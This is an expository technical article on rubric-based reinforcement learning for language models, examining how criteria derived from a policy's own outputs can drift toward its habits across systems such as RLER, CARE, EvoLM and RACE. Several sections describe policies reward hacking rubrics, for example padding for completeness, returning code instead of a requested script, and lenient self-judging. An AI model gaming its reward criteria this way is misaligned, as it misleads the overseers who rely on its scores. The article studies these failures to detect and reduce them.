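# Self-referential drift when rewards are derived from a policy's own outputs

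## Rubric rewards and the meaning of self-referential drift

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Much of what people want from language models can't be checked this way, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a second language model applies to each output. Some training systems also base the criteria on what the model in training has just produced. Because the criteria then come from the same model they are used to score, over many rounds they could take on that model's style, omissions and mistakes, a change that can be called self-referential drift.

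The model in training is the policy. One complete attempt by the policy at a prompt, including any searches it makes, is a rollout.

### Scoring a report that has no answer key

If a research agent answers the question of whether intermittent fasting lowers blood pressure with six pages and citations, no program can mark those pages right or wrong. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of such tasks: overall quality has no automatic verifier, the output has to meet several requirements at once, and many different outputs would be acceptable. Research reports are even harder to grade. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open research agent of the same name, points out that the qualities of a good answer are often under-specified, and that a grader needs current outside information that a model does not hold in memory.

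The easiest way to score a response is to ask a strong model for a mark out of ten. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with scoring against a rubric written for each prompt. A strong model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, for roughly 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. One medical prompt gives the blood values of a patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to administer in the first four hours. Its rubric gives a weight of 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and 2 to an optional remark about what the base deficit means. A smaller model, the judge, applied the rubric to each response, and the rubrics stayed fixed during training.

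The best policy trained this way beat the one trained on marks out of ten by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. That policy came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Another variant scored every criterion separately and took a weighted average. It did a little worse but is easier to inspect, and Shao and colleagues use a version of it:

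S = (sum of weight × judge score) / (sum of positive weights)

Their judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A made-up rubric for the fasting report might produce this:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at least two randomized trials | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gives the size of the effect and its uncertainty | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discusses patients already on blood-pressure drugs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
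| Copies passages word for word from sources | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The products add up to 3 and the positive weights to 6, so S = 0.5. If the report had not copied from its sources, it would have scored 4/6, or about 0.67.

A score of 0.5 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of this work, supplies the comparison by having the policy answer the same prompt several times (16 times in the runs by Gunjal and colleagues). Each rollout then gets an advantage:

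advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four fasting reports score 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal et al., 2026) explains that the advantage multiplies the update for every token of the rollout, so a positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in their context and a negative one makes them less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that, in practice, the denominator also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero when all the scores are equal.

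Subtracting the mean cancels any criterion that all four reports pass or all four fail. If all four cite two trials, that criterion adds 3/6 to every score and 3/6 to the mean. If all four fail it, it adds nothing to either. GRPO therefore does not penalize the policy for a shared blind spot, meaning a fault or omission common to every rollout for a prompt, even when the rubric has a criterion for it.

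### Why developers rewrite rubrics during training

Fixed rubrics become less useful during training in two ways. One is saturation, where nearly all rollouts meet the criteria, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Gandhi and colleagues trained an agent to operate simulated phone apps. Its pass rate on a fixed rubric rose to the mid-90s within about 25 of 100 training steps and stayed there. The final policy completed 81 percent of held-out ordinary tasks, so it still had plenty to learn, but the rubric provided little signal for further improvement.

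The other is exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on fixed rubrics with a weak judge, then had a panel of three stronger models from different families re-score the same answers on the same criteria. The weak judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's flattened out. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65 percent. With a stronger judge in place of the weak one, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend.

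Even a perfect judge rewards the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. With the stronger judge, evaluators that used the rubric still preferred the trained policy, while evaluators that saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present. Factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for reward hacking, in which a hacked response y earns about the same rubric score as a good reference answer ŷ, r(y) ≈ r(ŷ), but has far lower true quality, q(y) ≪ q(ŷ). Either some criterion has a loophole or the rubric omits the fault that the policy exploits. Nobody can list every such fault in advance, so the natural remedy is to update the rubric during training.

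A toy experiment by Shao and colleagues supports basing rubric criteria on the policy's own outputs. They repeatedly trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some of the resulting "surveys" contained Python code, which the criterion did not address. In a parallel run, a model read the rollouts and added new criteria, some of which penalized irrelevant code, and the code became rarer. Someone who had not seen the outputs would be unlikely to write a criterion about code.

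### What drift is

Self-referential drift is a movement of the grading criteria toward the policy's own habits or errors, caused by deriving the criteria from its outputs. It could start when a rubric generator, the model that writes the criteria, compares the current rollouts and bases the criteria on what it finds. The judge applies those criteria, GRPO updates the policy, and the generator then writes new criteria from the updated policy's rollouts.

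In the fasting reports example, the policy might tend to end each section with a bulleted summary and never check whether a trial has been retracted. Some summaries are tidier than others, so a generator that looks for differences can easily produce the criterion "summarizes each section clearly." No contrast among the reports points to retractions, because none of the reports check for them. In the next round the summaries are all tidy, and the generator looks for a finer difference, perhaps in how crisp they are. After enough rounds the rubric could amount to a description of a very polished report by this particular policy. This isn't inevitable, since a capable generator might include retractions unprompted, or a retrieved document might mention one. But Li and colleagues make a related criticism of existing methods, arguing that without a reliable reference answer, comparing arbitrary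 rollouts picks up incidental differences in behavior instead of real gaps in quality.

Other researchers working on these methods have raised this worry in general terms. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating rubric and policy together risks feedback loops and "criterion drift." *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) lists among its risks that rubrics may inherit blind spots from the models that write and apply them, and that repeated optimization can amplify these blind spots. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly cautions about misspecified criteria and quirks of the judge. These warnings are sensible, but they are not measurements of drift.

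Self-referential drift differs from hacking a fixed rubric in that the rubric changes along with the policy. When the rubric is fixed, anyone can go back to the original criteria and see what they failed to cover. Under drift, padding that once exploited a loose criterion about completeness might later become an explicit requirement for thoroughness, and meeting that requirement would no longer count as cheating under the rubric.

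Saturation, by contrast, has no direction. Tian and colleagues count a criterion as saturated when every sampled output gets full credit, which can happen to an excellent criterion because the policy has learned to meet it. Saturation can still lead to drift because it is a common reason for replacing a criterion, and each replacement may introduce the policy's habits into the rubric.

Loss of diversity is a change in the policy's outputs, and it can happen without a rubric. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from task outcomes alone, traces one kind of narrowing to an averaging rule in the training loss that steers the policy toward the short attempts it already produces. The paper calls this "policy drift," but it is distinct from self-referential drift. Narrowing also need not raise the rubric score. In a rubric-trained run in *Autorubric* (2026), the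 entropy of the policy (roughly, how varied its outputs are) declined late in training, and the validation score dropped with it, from a peak of 0.795 to 0.629. A drifting rubric would tend to keep the score high, because its criteria would have come to suit the policy. Narrowing could still make drift worse, because less varied rollouts give the generator less to contrast.

### What would count as evidence

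A finding of drift needs two observations together: the criteria move toward the policy's habits, and an independent standard shows no matching gain.

A change in a rubric is little evidence on its own that the rubric has improved. Shan and Shao describe a system called EvoLM whose criteria went from vague instructions such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific ones, for example that the answer is 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. The same change in wording would improve the rubric if 144 is correct, but would make it enforce an error if 144 is a mistake that the policy keeps making.

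Shan and Shao also propose measuring movement by scoring a frozen set of reference answers early and late in training, then taking one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. They intend this for what they call semantic drift, where a criterion keeps its wording but its application changes, and they say the measure still needs empirical validation. The same calculation would work for criteria whose wording changes, but it would give only the amount of movement, not the direction. Measuring direction would require a frozen set that includes equally good answers by other models or by people, so that a growing preference for the policy's own manner could be detected.

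The independent standard must also be chosen carefully. Training optimizes the proxy score, while a gold score comes from a more trusted evaluator that training does not use. Mahmoud and colleagues could expose a weak judge by having a better panel re-score answers on the same rubric. This would not expose drift, because a better judge would still apply criteria that had gone wrong. Their other comparison, with evaluators that see no rubric, is better suited to detecting drift. Expert rubrics written beforehand would also work, as would executable tests for tasks that have them.

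A gap between proxy and gold scores can have causes other than self-referential drift. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on outside benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. They suspect that the judges and rubrics used in training did not match those used by the benchmarks. Because drift is defined partly by its cause, the most convincing test would be to compare two runs that differ only in whether the criteria come from the policy's rollouts or from elsewhere.

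### Where the loop can close

The policy can influence its own reward by supplying the material from which the criteria are drawn, writing the criteria, or judging outputs against them. An anchor is any part of the reward that the policy's outputs do not determine.

The material used to write a rubric matters even when the rubric is fixed. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics written by consulting reference answers, it scored 35.9 percent on a HealthBench subset, compared with 32.0 percent for rubrics written without them. DR Tulu's rubric generator takes as input both the policy's rollouts and the documents the policy retrieved. Those documents are outside evidence, but they come from the policy's own searches.

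The model that writes the rubrics can be anything from an unrelated model to the policy itself. OnlineRubrics, a comparison method in *EvoRubrics* (2026), uses an external language model. RLCER, a baseline in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), trains one set of parameters both to solve problems and to write rubrics. One version of DR Tulu falls in between, using the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B, as both rubric generator and judge. After 1,000 steps, that version averaged 58.3 on four outside benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 59.6 with stronger outside models.

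Using the policy as the judge introduces another bias. When Gandhi and colleagues had the policy re-judge their outside judge's decisions, the two agreed 89.4 percent of the time, but the policy was more lenient: it passed 30.4 percent of the criteria that the outside judge had failed, and failed only 1.3 percent of those it had passed. They also trained with the policy in the judge's place, requiring three passing verdicts in a row to offset the leniency. Because the judge in their system also proposes the criteria, this closed the loop at all three places. The policy still improved over a hundred steps, though less than with the outside judge. Measured by unit tests not used in training, it went from completing 69.4 percent of the ordinary held-out tasks to 81.1 percent, compared with 85.3 percent with the outside judge.

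## How training systems turn a policy's outputs into reward criteria

Training systems that base their criteria on a policy's outputs differ in how much they rely on outside models. In RLER, OnlineRubrics and CARE, an outside model reads the policy's answers and writes the criteria. DR-Rubric can have the policy write them instead. EvoRubrics, EvoLM and RACE train the rubric generator, using the policy's answers to help determine which rubrics earn a reward.

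### Criteria drawn from a group of rollouts

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with a method they named Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics, or RLER. Each prompt has a persistent list of criteria and an active list. The persistent list comes from a web or paper search that uses the prompt itself as the query. GPT-4.1-mini reads the top ten results and writes criteria from them before training starts, so the policy has no influence on this list, and its criteria stay in the rubric until training ends. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 prompts came from Gunjal and colleagues with rubrics already attached, and those rubrics took the place of the search-based list.)

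The active list changes whenever the prompt comes up in training:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts, each with its own searches and final answer.
2. GPT-4.1 receives the prompt, all eight rollouts with the documents they retrieved, and every existing criterion. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if it finds the existing ones sufficient.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the rollouts on both lists, including the new criteria, and GRPO uses the totals to update the policy.
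4. A program computes the standard deviation of each active criterion's scores across the eight rollouts. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the rest, starting with the highest.

The new criteria thus score the same rollouts that GPT-4.1 read in order to write them.

A positive criterion describes a strength or relevant knowledge that some rollout shows and the rubric does not yet reward. If one of eight reports on intermittent fasting mentions a trial in patients who already take blood-pressure drugs, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion about such patients. A negative criterion describes a failure, and Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. They instruct GPT-4.1 to leave out any criterion that applies equally to all the responses it is shown.

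The last step enforces the same preference numerically. If the judge gives only zeros and ones, a criterion that four of the eight rollouts meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single rollout meets has about 0.33. A criterion that all or none of the rollouts meet has a standard deviation of zero, so the rule removes it from the active list. The rule does not apply to the persistent list.

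Shao and colleagues argue that a model can write useful criteria for answers it might not be able to produce itself because the rubric generator has "privileged information." The policy writes each rollout using only that rollout's searches. The generator receives the findings of eight separate searches, which help it check facts, and eight answers side by side, which help it judge relative quality. This makes checking an answer easier than producing one, and the policy can learn from the difference. By contrast, methods that compare answers without retrieved documents can, in their view, only rework information already in the model.

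The argument is convincing for facts that some rollouts find and others miss. It is less convincing for facts that every rollout misses, which only the persistent criteria or GPT-4.1's own knowledge could reveal. It also depends on the generator receiving the documents. In the version of DR Tulu where Qwen3-8B both writes and judges, the full rollouts would not fit in the generator's context window, so it compares only the final answers, without the retrieved evidence.

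RLER also includes rewards that don't depend on a rubric generator. A format reward checks for an answer, a citation and a search query in the right markup, and a search reward rises with the number of searches, up to three. For the citation reward, a model breaks the answer into claims and checks whether the cited passages support them. This reward slowed training considerably, so Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 and back on from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000.

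### Criteria drawn from pairs of answers

OnlineRubrics compares two answers at a time. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written rubrics, which average about 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for expert science prompts. The paper uses an example to show what such rubrics miss. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but beside the point.

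For each prompt, the current policy and a control policy write answers. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, one pair at a time, and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria with positive weights. A second prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the policy's answers on both the human criteria and the new ones, and GRPO updates the policy. In the published pseudocode, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so a criterion lasts only if o3-mini derives it again.

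o3-mini must base every new criterion on one of the two responses, and its prompt includes the instruction "Do not use your own knowledge to introduce new criteria." RLER's prompt has no such ban. o3-mini's new criteria therefore come entirely from contrasts between two versions of the same model, while the human rubric remains in the reward as an anchor. o3-mini is also instructed to look for answers that exploit the rubric or switch languages in a way that might confuse the grader.

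Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward U is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, some in the rubric (E, for explicit) and some missing from it (I, for implicit):

U = w_E · f_E + w_I · f_I

Here f is the list of zeros and ones that the grader assigns and w the list of weights. Training on the incomplete rubric uses only the first term, R = w_E · f_E. They prove that the gradient from R, meaning the direction and size of the training update, differs from the gradient from U by at most

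c × (sum of the absolute values of the weights in w_I)

where c measures the typical size of the policy's own gradient. Moving a criterion from the missing part to the rubric shrinks the sum and tightens the bound. The proof takes for granted that whatever o3-mini adds belongs on the true list. A criterion that rewards a quirk of the policy does not shrink the sum at all, and its own weight can add to the error.

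Li and colleagues designed CARE because they thought comparisons of this kind lacked a reliable standard. They complain about incidental differences between rollouts, and they also object that a judge without a good example has to recognize new exploits from memory and that rubrics grow without limit because older methods only append to them. The last objection does not fit the published algorithms well, since RLER keeps at most five active criteria per prompt and OnlineRubrics starts its list over.

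CARE supplies the missing standard before training, in the form of reference answers. GPT-4.1 writes one answer to each prompt with the prompt's rubric in view, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 check it independently. Li and colleagues started with 10,000 prompts and chose 9,000 for training from those whose answers both models accepted. They call these answers "anchor responses."

During training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores each rollout by the fraction of criteria it meets. CARE then compares the highest-scoring rollout with the GPT-4.1 answer. Li and colleagues focus on the top rollout because it is the most likely to contain an exploit, and because a rubric that doesn't separate good rollouts from bad ones among the highest scorers will train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

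The comparison starts with the criteria that the top rollout meets, since a rollout cannot exploit a criterion it fails. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks whether the rollout satisfies it in substance, as the GPT-4.1 answer does, or only on the surface. If it finds an exploit, the Adaptive branch rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition labeled "[Resist]." In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy returned Python code. The GPT-4.1 answer was a broadcast script, which made the misreading obvious, and CARE added a criterion requiring a sports announcement rather than a program.

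If there is no exploit, the Chase branch finds the most important substantive difference between the two answers and writes it into the rubric. For a question about music and plant growth, an existing criterion required detailed examples and specific studies. The policy had satisfied it with a general discussion of mechanisms, while the GPT-4.1 answer described actual studies. The revised criterion required at least two named studies or experiments.

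The Chase branch can also turn an advantage of the rollout into a criterion. Li and colleagues intended this, so that the policy would not have to imitate GPT-4.1. But if Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct misclassifies one of the policy's habits as an advantage, this is also the most direct way for that habit to enter a CARE rubric.

A violated prohibition costs the rollout its whole reward:

veto reward = (fraction of criteria met) × (product of the scores on all [Resist] criteria)

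Each score is 0 or 1, so one violation makes the product zero. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, one of them a [Resist] criterion. A rollout that violates it and meets the other nine would get 0.9 under simple averaging, so the exploit would lower the reward by only 0.1. Under the veto it gets 0, even if the prohibition is a mistake.

The paper gives two accounts of when a revision takes effect. Its pseudocode applies the revised rubric in the same training step, but in its discussion of the training curves, the revision applies the next time the prompt comes up. With 9,000 prompts in batches of 96, that is about 94 steps later, so each revised rubric would be based on the policy as it was about 94 updates earlier.

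### A policy that researches its own criteria

OnlineRubrics and CARE both need a strong outside model throughout training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-Rubric, a system that can write criteria without one. The paper treats writing a rubric as a research task, because a model has to look things up before it can know what a good answer must contain.

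A model starts with the prompt and searches for relevant facts, requirements on the answer's structure, and common mistakes. It chooses each query based on earlier results, up to a set number of rounds. It then condenses its notes into a limited number of yes-or-no criteria. Two of the paper's examples are that a response should cover at least two efficient attention methods (attention is how a language model relates the words in a text to each other) and should not claim that standard attention takes O(n log n) time. All criteria count equally, and the reward is the fraction that the judge marks as met.

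In the ordinary version, GPT-5 or Gemini does this research once. In the bootstrap version the policy does it, and the process repeats:

rubrics for round t = research and writing by policy t

policy t+1 = policy t after GRPO training on those rubrics

The first policy is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of tool use by the larger Qwen3-32B. Mei and colleagues ran up to three rounds. They mention new queries for each round when describing the method, but they used the same 1,000 prompts in every round of the experiments. Only the task of generating rubrics passes from one model to another, while the judge remains a separate component.

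DR-Rubric can still be circular even though, unlike RLER, it never shows the policy's answers to the rubric generator, because the policy determines what to search for, which results matter, and which findings deserve a criterion. If it fails to check whether a fasting trial has been retracted when writing a report, it may well fail to check when writing the rubric. RLER's persistent criteria come from a search the policy did not choose, but the bootstrap has no such search. Mei and colleagues expect the rubrics to improve as the policy does, and they describe the loop as limited by the model's own reasoning ability.

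### Rewarding the rubric generator

DR-Rubric trains its policy on answers but never on writing rubrics, so any improvement in its rubric writing is a side effect. EvoRubrics trains both answering and rubric writing. It attaches two adapters to one base model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior while the base weights stay fixed. The model is the policy when one adapter is active and the rubric generator when the other is. *EvoRubrics* argues that the shared base keeps the two at a similar level of ability, so the generator can track what the policy can currently do.

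The generator sees only the prompt. It never reads an answer before writing, so the policy's outputs reach the criteria by a less direct route than in RLER, through the reward that trains the generator. At each step the policy writes several answers and the generator several complete rubrics, and an outside judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer on every rubric. With three answers and two rubrics, the scores might be:

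| | Rubric A | Rubric B | Policy's reward (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Answer 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

Each answer earns its average across the rubrics. Each rubric earns a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Discrimination** is the standard deviation of the rubric's column. Rubric A gets about 0.24 and rubric B gets 0.
- **Diversity** measures how different the criteria within one rubric are from each other. A separate model converts each criterion into a vector, and the term is half the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors.
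- **Alignment** is a similarity rating from 0 to 10 that the judge gives after comparing the rubric with an expert's rubric for the same prompt, divided by 10.
- **Constructiveness** tests whether the rubric is useful as advice. The policy revises each answer with the generated rubric in hand, and the term is the average gain in score on the expert's rubric.

If the revisions raise the average score on the expert's rubric from 0.40 to 0.55, the constructiveness term is 0.15. GRPO then updates both adapters, comparing answers with other answers and rubrics with other rubrics.

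The expert rubrics are the physicians' criteria for 4,000 HealthBench prompts, and two of the four terms use them. The paper justifies the alignment term as a way to stop the generator from drifting toward "arbitrary or overly idiosyncratic" criteria, a concern close to self-referential drift.

A self-supervised variant handles prompts without expert rubrics. It keeps discrimination and diversity, drops alignment, and uses the generated rubric itself to measure how much revision improves the answers. In the full version, a criterion for crisper section summaries earns a constructiveness reward only if the revised answers also do better by the physicians' standards. In the self-supervised variant, it earns that reward whenever the policy can make its summaries crisper on request. The outside judge still decides whether the summaries are crisper, but nothing outside the loop tests whether crisper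 summaries matter.

### Preference pairs without outside labels

A rubric generator can also learn from pairs of answers where one is supposedly better. A rubric is then good if it leads the judge to score that answer higher. People or a strong model usually decide which answer is better, but *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CARE's) gets all its pairs from the policy.

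EvoLM uses a single Qwen3-8B as both the policy and the rubric generator, switching between the roles by changing the prompt. The judge is Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and its weights never change. Training alternates between policy phases and rubric phases of 50 steps each. In a policy phase, the generator writes one rubric for each question, the policy writes eight answers, and the judge's scores are the rewards. In a rubric phase, the generator writes several candidate rubrics for a question, and the judge applies each one to a pair of the policy's answers. As in EvoRubrics, the generator receives only the question.

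The theory behind this treats the rubric as a hidden explanation for why one answer, a⁺, is better than another, a⁻. Given a rubric r, the probability of the observed preference is

p(a⁺ beats a⁻) = σ(J(a⁺) − J(a⁻))

where J is the judge's score under that rubric, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a larger lead for a⁺ gives a higher probability. The generator should write rubrics that make the observed preferences likely without moving too far from the model it started as. In practice, Li and colleagues replace the logarithm of this probability with the difference itself and add a term for valid formatting:

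rubric reward = 0.7 × (J(a⁺) − J(a⁻)) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the rubric follows the structure the judge needs and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that gives the preferred answer 0.8 and the other 0.5 earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. A valid rubric that reverses those scores earns 0.09. Once every candidate rubric is valid, the format term cancels under GRPO, so only the score difference separates them.

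Everything now depends on which answer counts as a⁺. EvoLM has three ways to decide, and picks among them at random with equal probability:

- **Temporal contrast** pairs a current answer with one that the policy gave to the same question 20 to 100 steps earlier. The current answer counts as better.
- **The inferred question** method takes an answer and has the policy guess what question it was answering. The policy then answers the guessed question, and this second answer counts as worse. If the original question was whether fasting lowers blood pressure and the guess is "What are the health effects of fasting?", the second answer will probably be less to the point.
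- **The rubric-conditioned** method has the policy answer the question twice, once with a rubric from the current generator in view and once without. The answer that had the rubric counts as better.

Li and colleagues justify temporal contrast by arguing that the policy improves during training. They add that the number of training steps between answers controls the difficulty, since answers 100 steps apart should differ more clearly than answers 20 steps apart. But the procedure doesn't check whether any particular later answer is better, and if the policy has only become wordier, the generator is rewarded for criteria that favor wordiness. The inferred question method is better justified, because the original question comes from the dataset and an answer to a different question is usually worse. The rubric-conditioned method assumes that the generator's current rubrics already improve answers,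 which is part of what training is meant to achieve.

RACE keeps EvoLM's main components: one Qwen3-8B in both roles, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge, and training prompts from the same collection. It changes the schedule and the source of the pairs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, which introduces RACE, objects that a fixed 50-step alternation does not account for whether the rubrics still distinguish between answers.

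After the judge scores eight answers to a prompt, RACE checks how much the scores vary. At the initial settings, a group fails this check if the standard deviation is 0.03 or less, or if at least 70 percent of the pairs are practically tied. RACE leaves failing groups out of the policy update. A program then measures how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly the same, RACE discards the group. If the answers vary but the scores do not, RACE attributes the failure to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, along with the gap between their scores, in a pool of up to 2,048 pairs. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training so that about a fifth of all groups fail.

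A rubric phase starts when enough groups have both high scores and little variation, and it ends when the generator's reward stops rising. During the phase, the generator writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored pair, and the judge scores both answers under each candidate. The candidate's reward is

(new gap) / (old gap, or 0.05 if that is larger), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The new gap is the new rubric's score for the answer stored as higher-scoring minus its score for the other. Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.90 and 0.80, a gap of 0.10. A new rubric that gives them 0.70 and 0.65 has a gap of 0.05 and earns 0.5. A rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.50 earns 1, the limit. A rubric that puts the second answer ahead by 0.05 earns −0.5, even if the second answer is better.

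EvoLM's temporal contrast relies on the passage of time, whereas RACE uses the previous rubric to choose which answer the next rubric should favor. It does this exactly when the previous rubric could hardly distinguish the answers, and if all the scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule makes the choice. RACE's pseudocode also generates rubrics from the same weights that it is updating as the policy, so the model that writes the criteria changes even during a policy phase.

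### The systems compared

In the table, "material" covers whatever the rubric generator reads and, where training shapes the generator, whatever determines its reward.

| System | Material | Who writes the criteria | Who judges | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLER | Eight rollouts and the documents they retrieved; an initial search on the prompt | GPT-4.1 (GPT-4.1-mini for the persistent list) | GPT-4.1-mini | Persistent criteria, writer, judge |
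| OnlineRubrics | Answers by the current policy and an earlier version of it | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Human-written rubric, writer, judge |
| CARE | The top rollout and an answer by GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | GPT-4.1's answers, writer, judge; the original criteria can change |
| DR-Rubric (bootstrap) | Documents that the policy searches for | The policy | A separate judge model | The prompts, and each rubric within a round |
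| EvoRubrics | The prompt; scores of the policy's answers; an expert rubric, except in the self-supervised variant | The policy's base model with a second adapter | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Expert rubrics where used, base model, judge |
| EvoLM | The question; pairs of the policy's answers, ordered by time or by how the policy produced them | The same model as the policy | Qwen3-1.7B | Judge, and the rules for ordering pairs |
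| RACE | The prompt; pairs of the policy's answers, ordered by an earlier rubric | The same model as the policy | Qwen3-1.7B | Judge, and the order of each stored pair |

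## What rubric selection rules can and cannot detect

Every system that changes its criteria during training needs a rule for choosing among them. RLER keeps criteria whose scores vary between rollouts. EvoLM rewards rubrics that favor later answers, RACE rewards rubrics that widen the gap between two answers in the direction set by an older rubric, and the self-supervised variant of EvoRubrics rewards rubrics that the policy can act on. None of these rules measures whether a criterion is correct or important. The formulas come from the papers. The consequences described here are inferences from those formulas, and the scores for the fasting reports are invented.

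### Equal spread, unequal value

Suppose four reports on intermittent fasting get these scores:

| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a primary source for each main claim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses descriptive headings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Notes the retraction of the key trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three criteria are on RLER's active list, the rule ranks sourcing and headings equally and deletes the retraction criterion. When scores are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of reports that meet the criterion. It is the same whether the two best reports meet the criterion or the two worst do. It also stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped, so a criterion and its exact opposite get the same rank.

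Generated rubrics sometimes contain reversed criteria, which penalize what they should reward. *EvoRubrics* includes a rubric, written by its generator during training, for a question about the urgent signs of severe throat swelling. The rubric takes 6 points off an answer for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, and 7 points off for listing specific signs such as stridor, a high-pitched breathing noise. Both penalties look like mistakes. EvoRubrics measures the spread of whole-rubric scores, but the variance that a single criterion contributes on its own is the same at −6 as at +6. Scoring answers with the physicians' rubrics is more likely to reveal the error, since an answer revised to leave out emergency instructions should score lower on them.

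RLER's rule also puts rare strengths at a disadvantage. In a group of eight reports, a criterion that only one report meets has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for one that two reports meet. If five criteria about headings and phrasing are each met by two to six reports, they fill the five places on the active list and push out a criterion for mentioning the retraction, which only one report does. That criterion still counts once, before the pruning.

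The variance argument applies only if trivial criteria reach the list. GPT-4.1 is prompted to group the responses by quality and then look for factors that separate the groups. If it does this well, every candidate is sound, and keeping the ones that best separate the rollouts is a sensible way to reduce the amount of judging. But selecting by standard deviation can't correct a bad proposal, so the quality of the rubric depends on GPT-4.1's initial judgment of which reports are good.

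### Blind spots in criteria and in exploration

Deleting the retraction criterion does not change the advantages GRPO assigns to these four reports. With three equally weighted criteria, the reports score 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Without the retraction criterion, they score 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. GRPO converts both sets of scores into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

The criterion starts to affect training when a report first meets it. Suppose report B mentions the retraction and nothing else changes. With the criterion, the advantages become 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Without it, B's advantage is still 0, so training doesn't make the mention more likely.

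The policy therefore needs both a rollout that mentions the retraction and a criterion that rewards it:

| | No report mentions the retraction | Some reports mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rubric has a criterion for it** | The criterion cancels out, and the policy learns nothing from it | Training favors the reports that mention it |
| **The rubric has no criterion for it** | The policy learns nothing about it | The mention earns nothing unless the generator adds a criterion |

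If some reports mention the retraction but the rubric has no criterion for it, a better rubric generator could fix the problem. If no report mentions it, the problem is in exploration, the range of answers the policy tries, and even a perfect rubric can't fix that by scoring alone.

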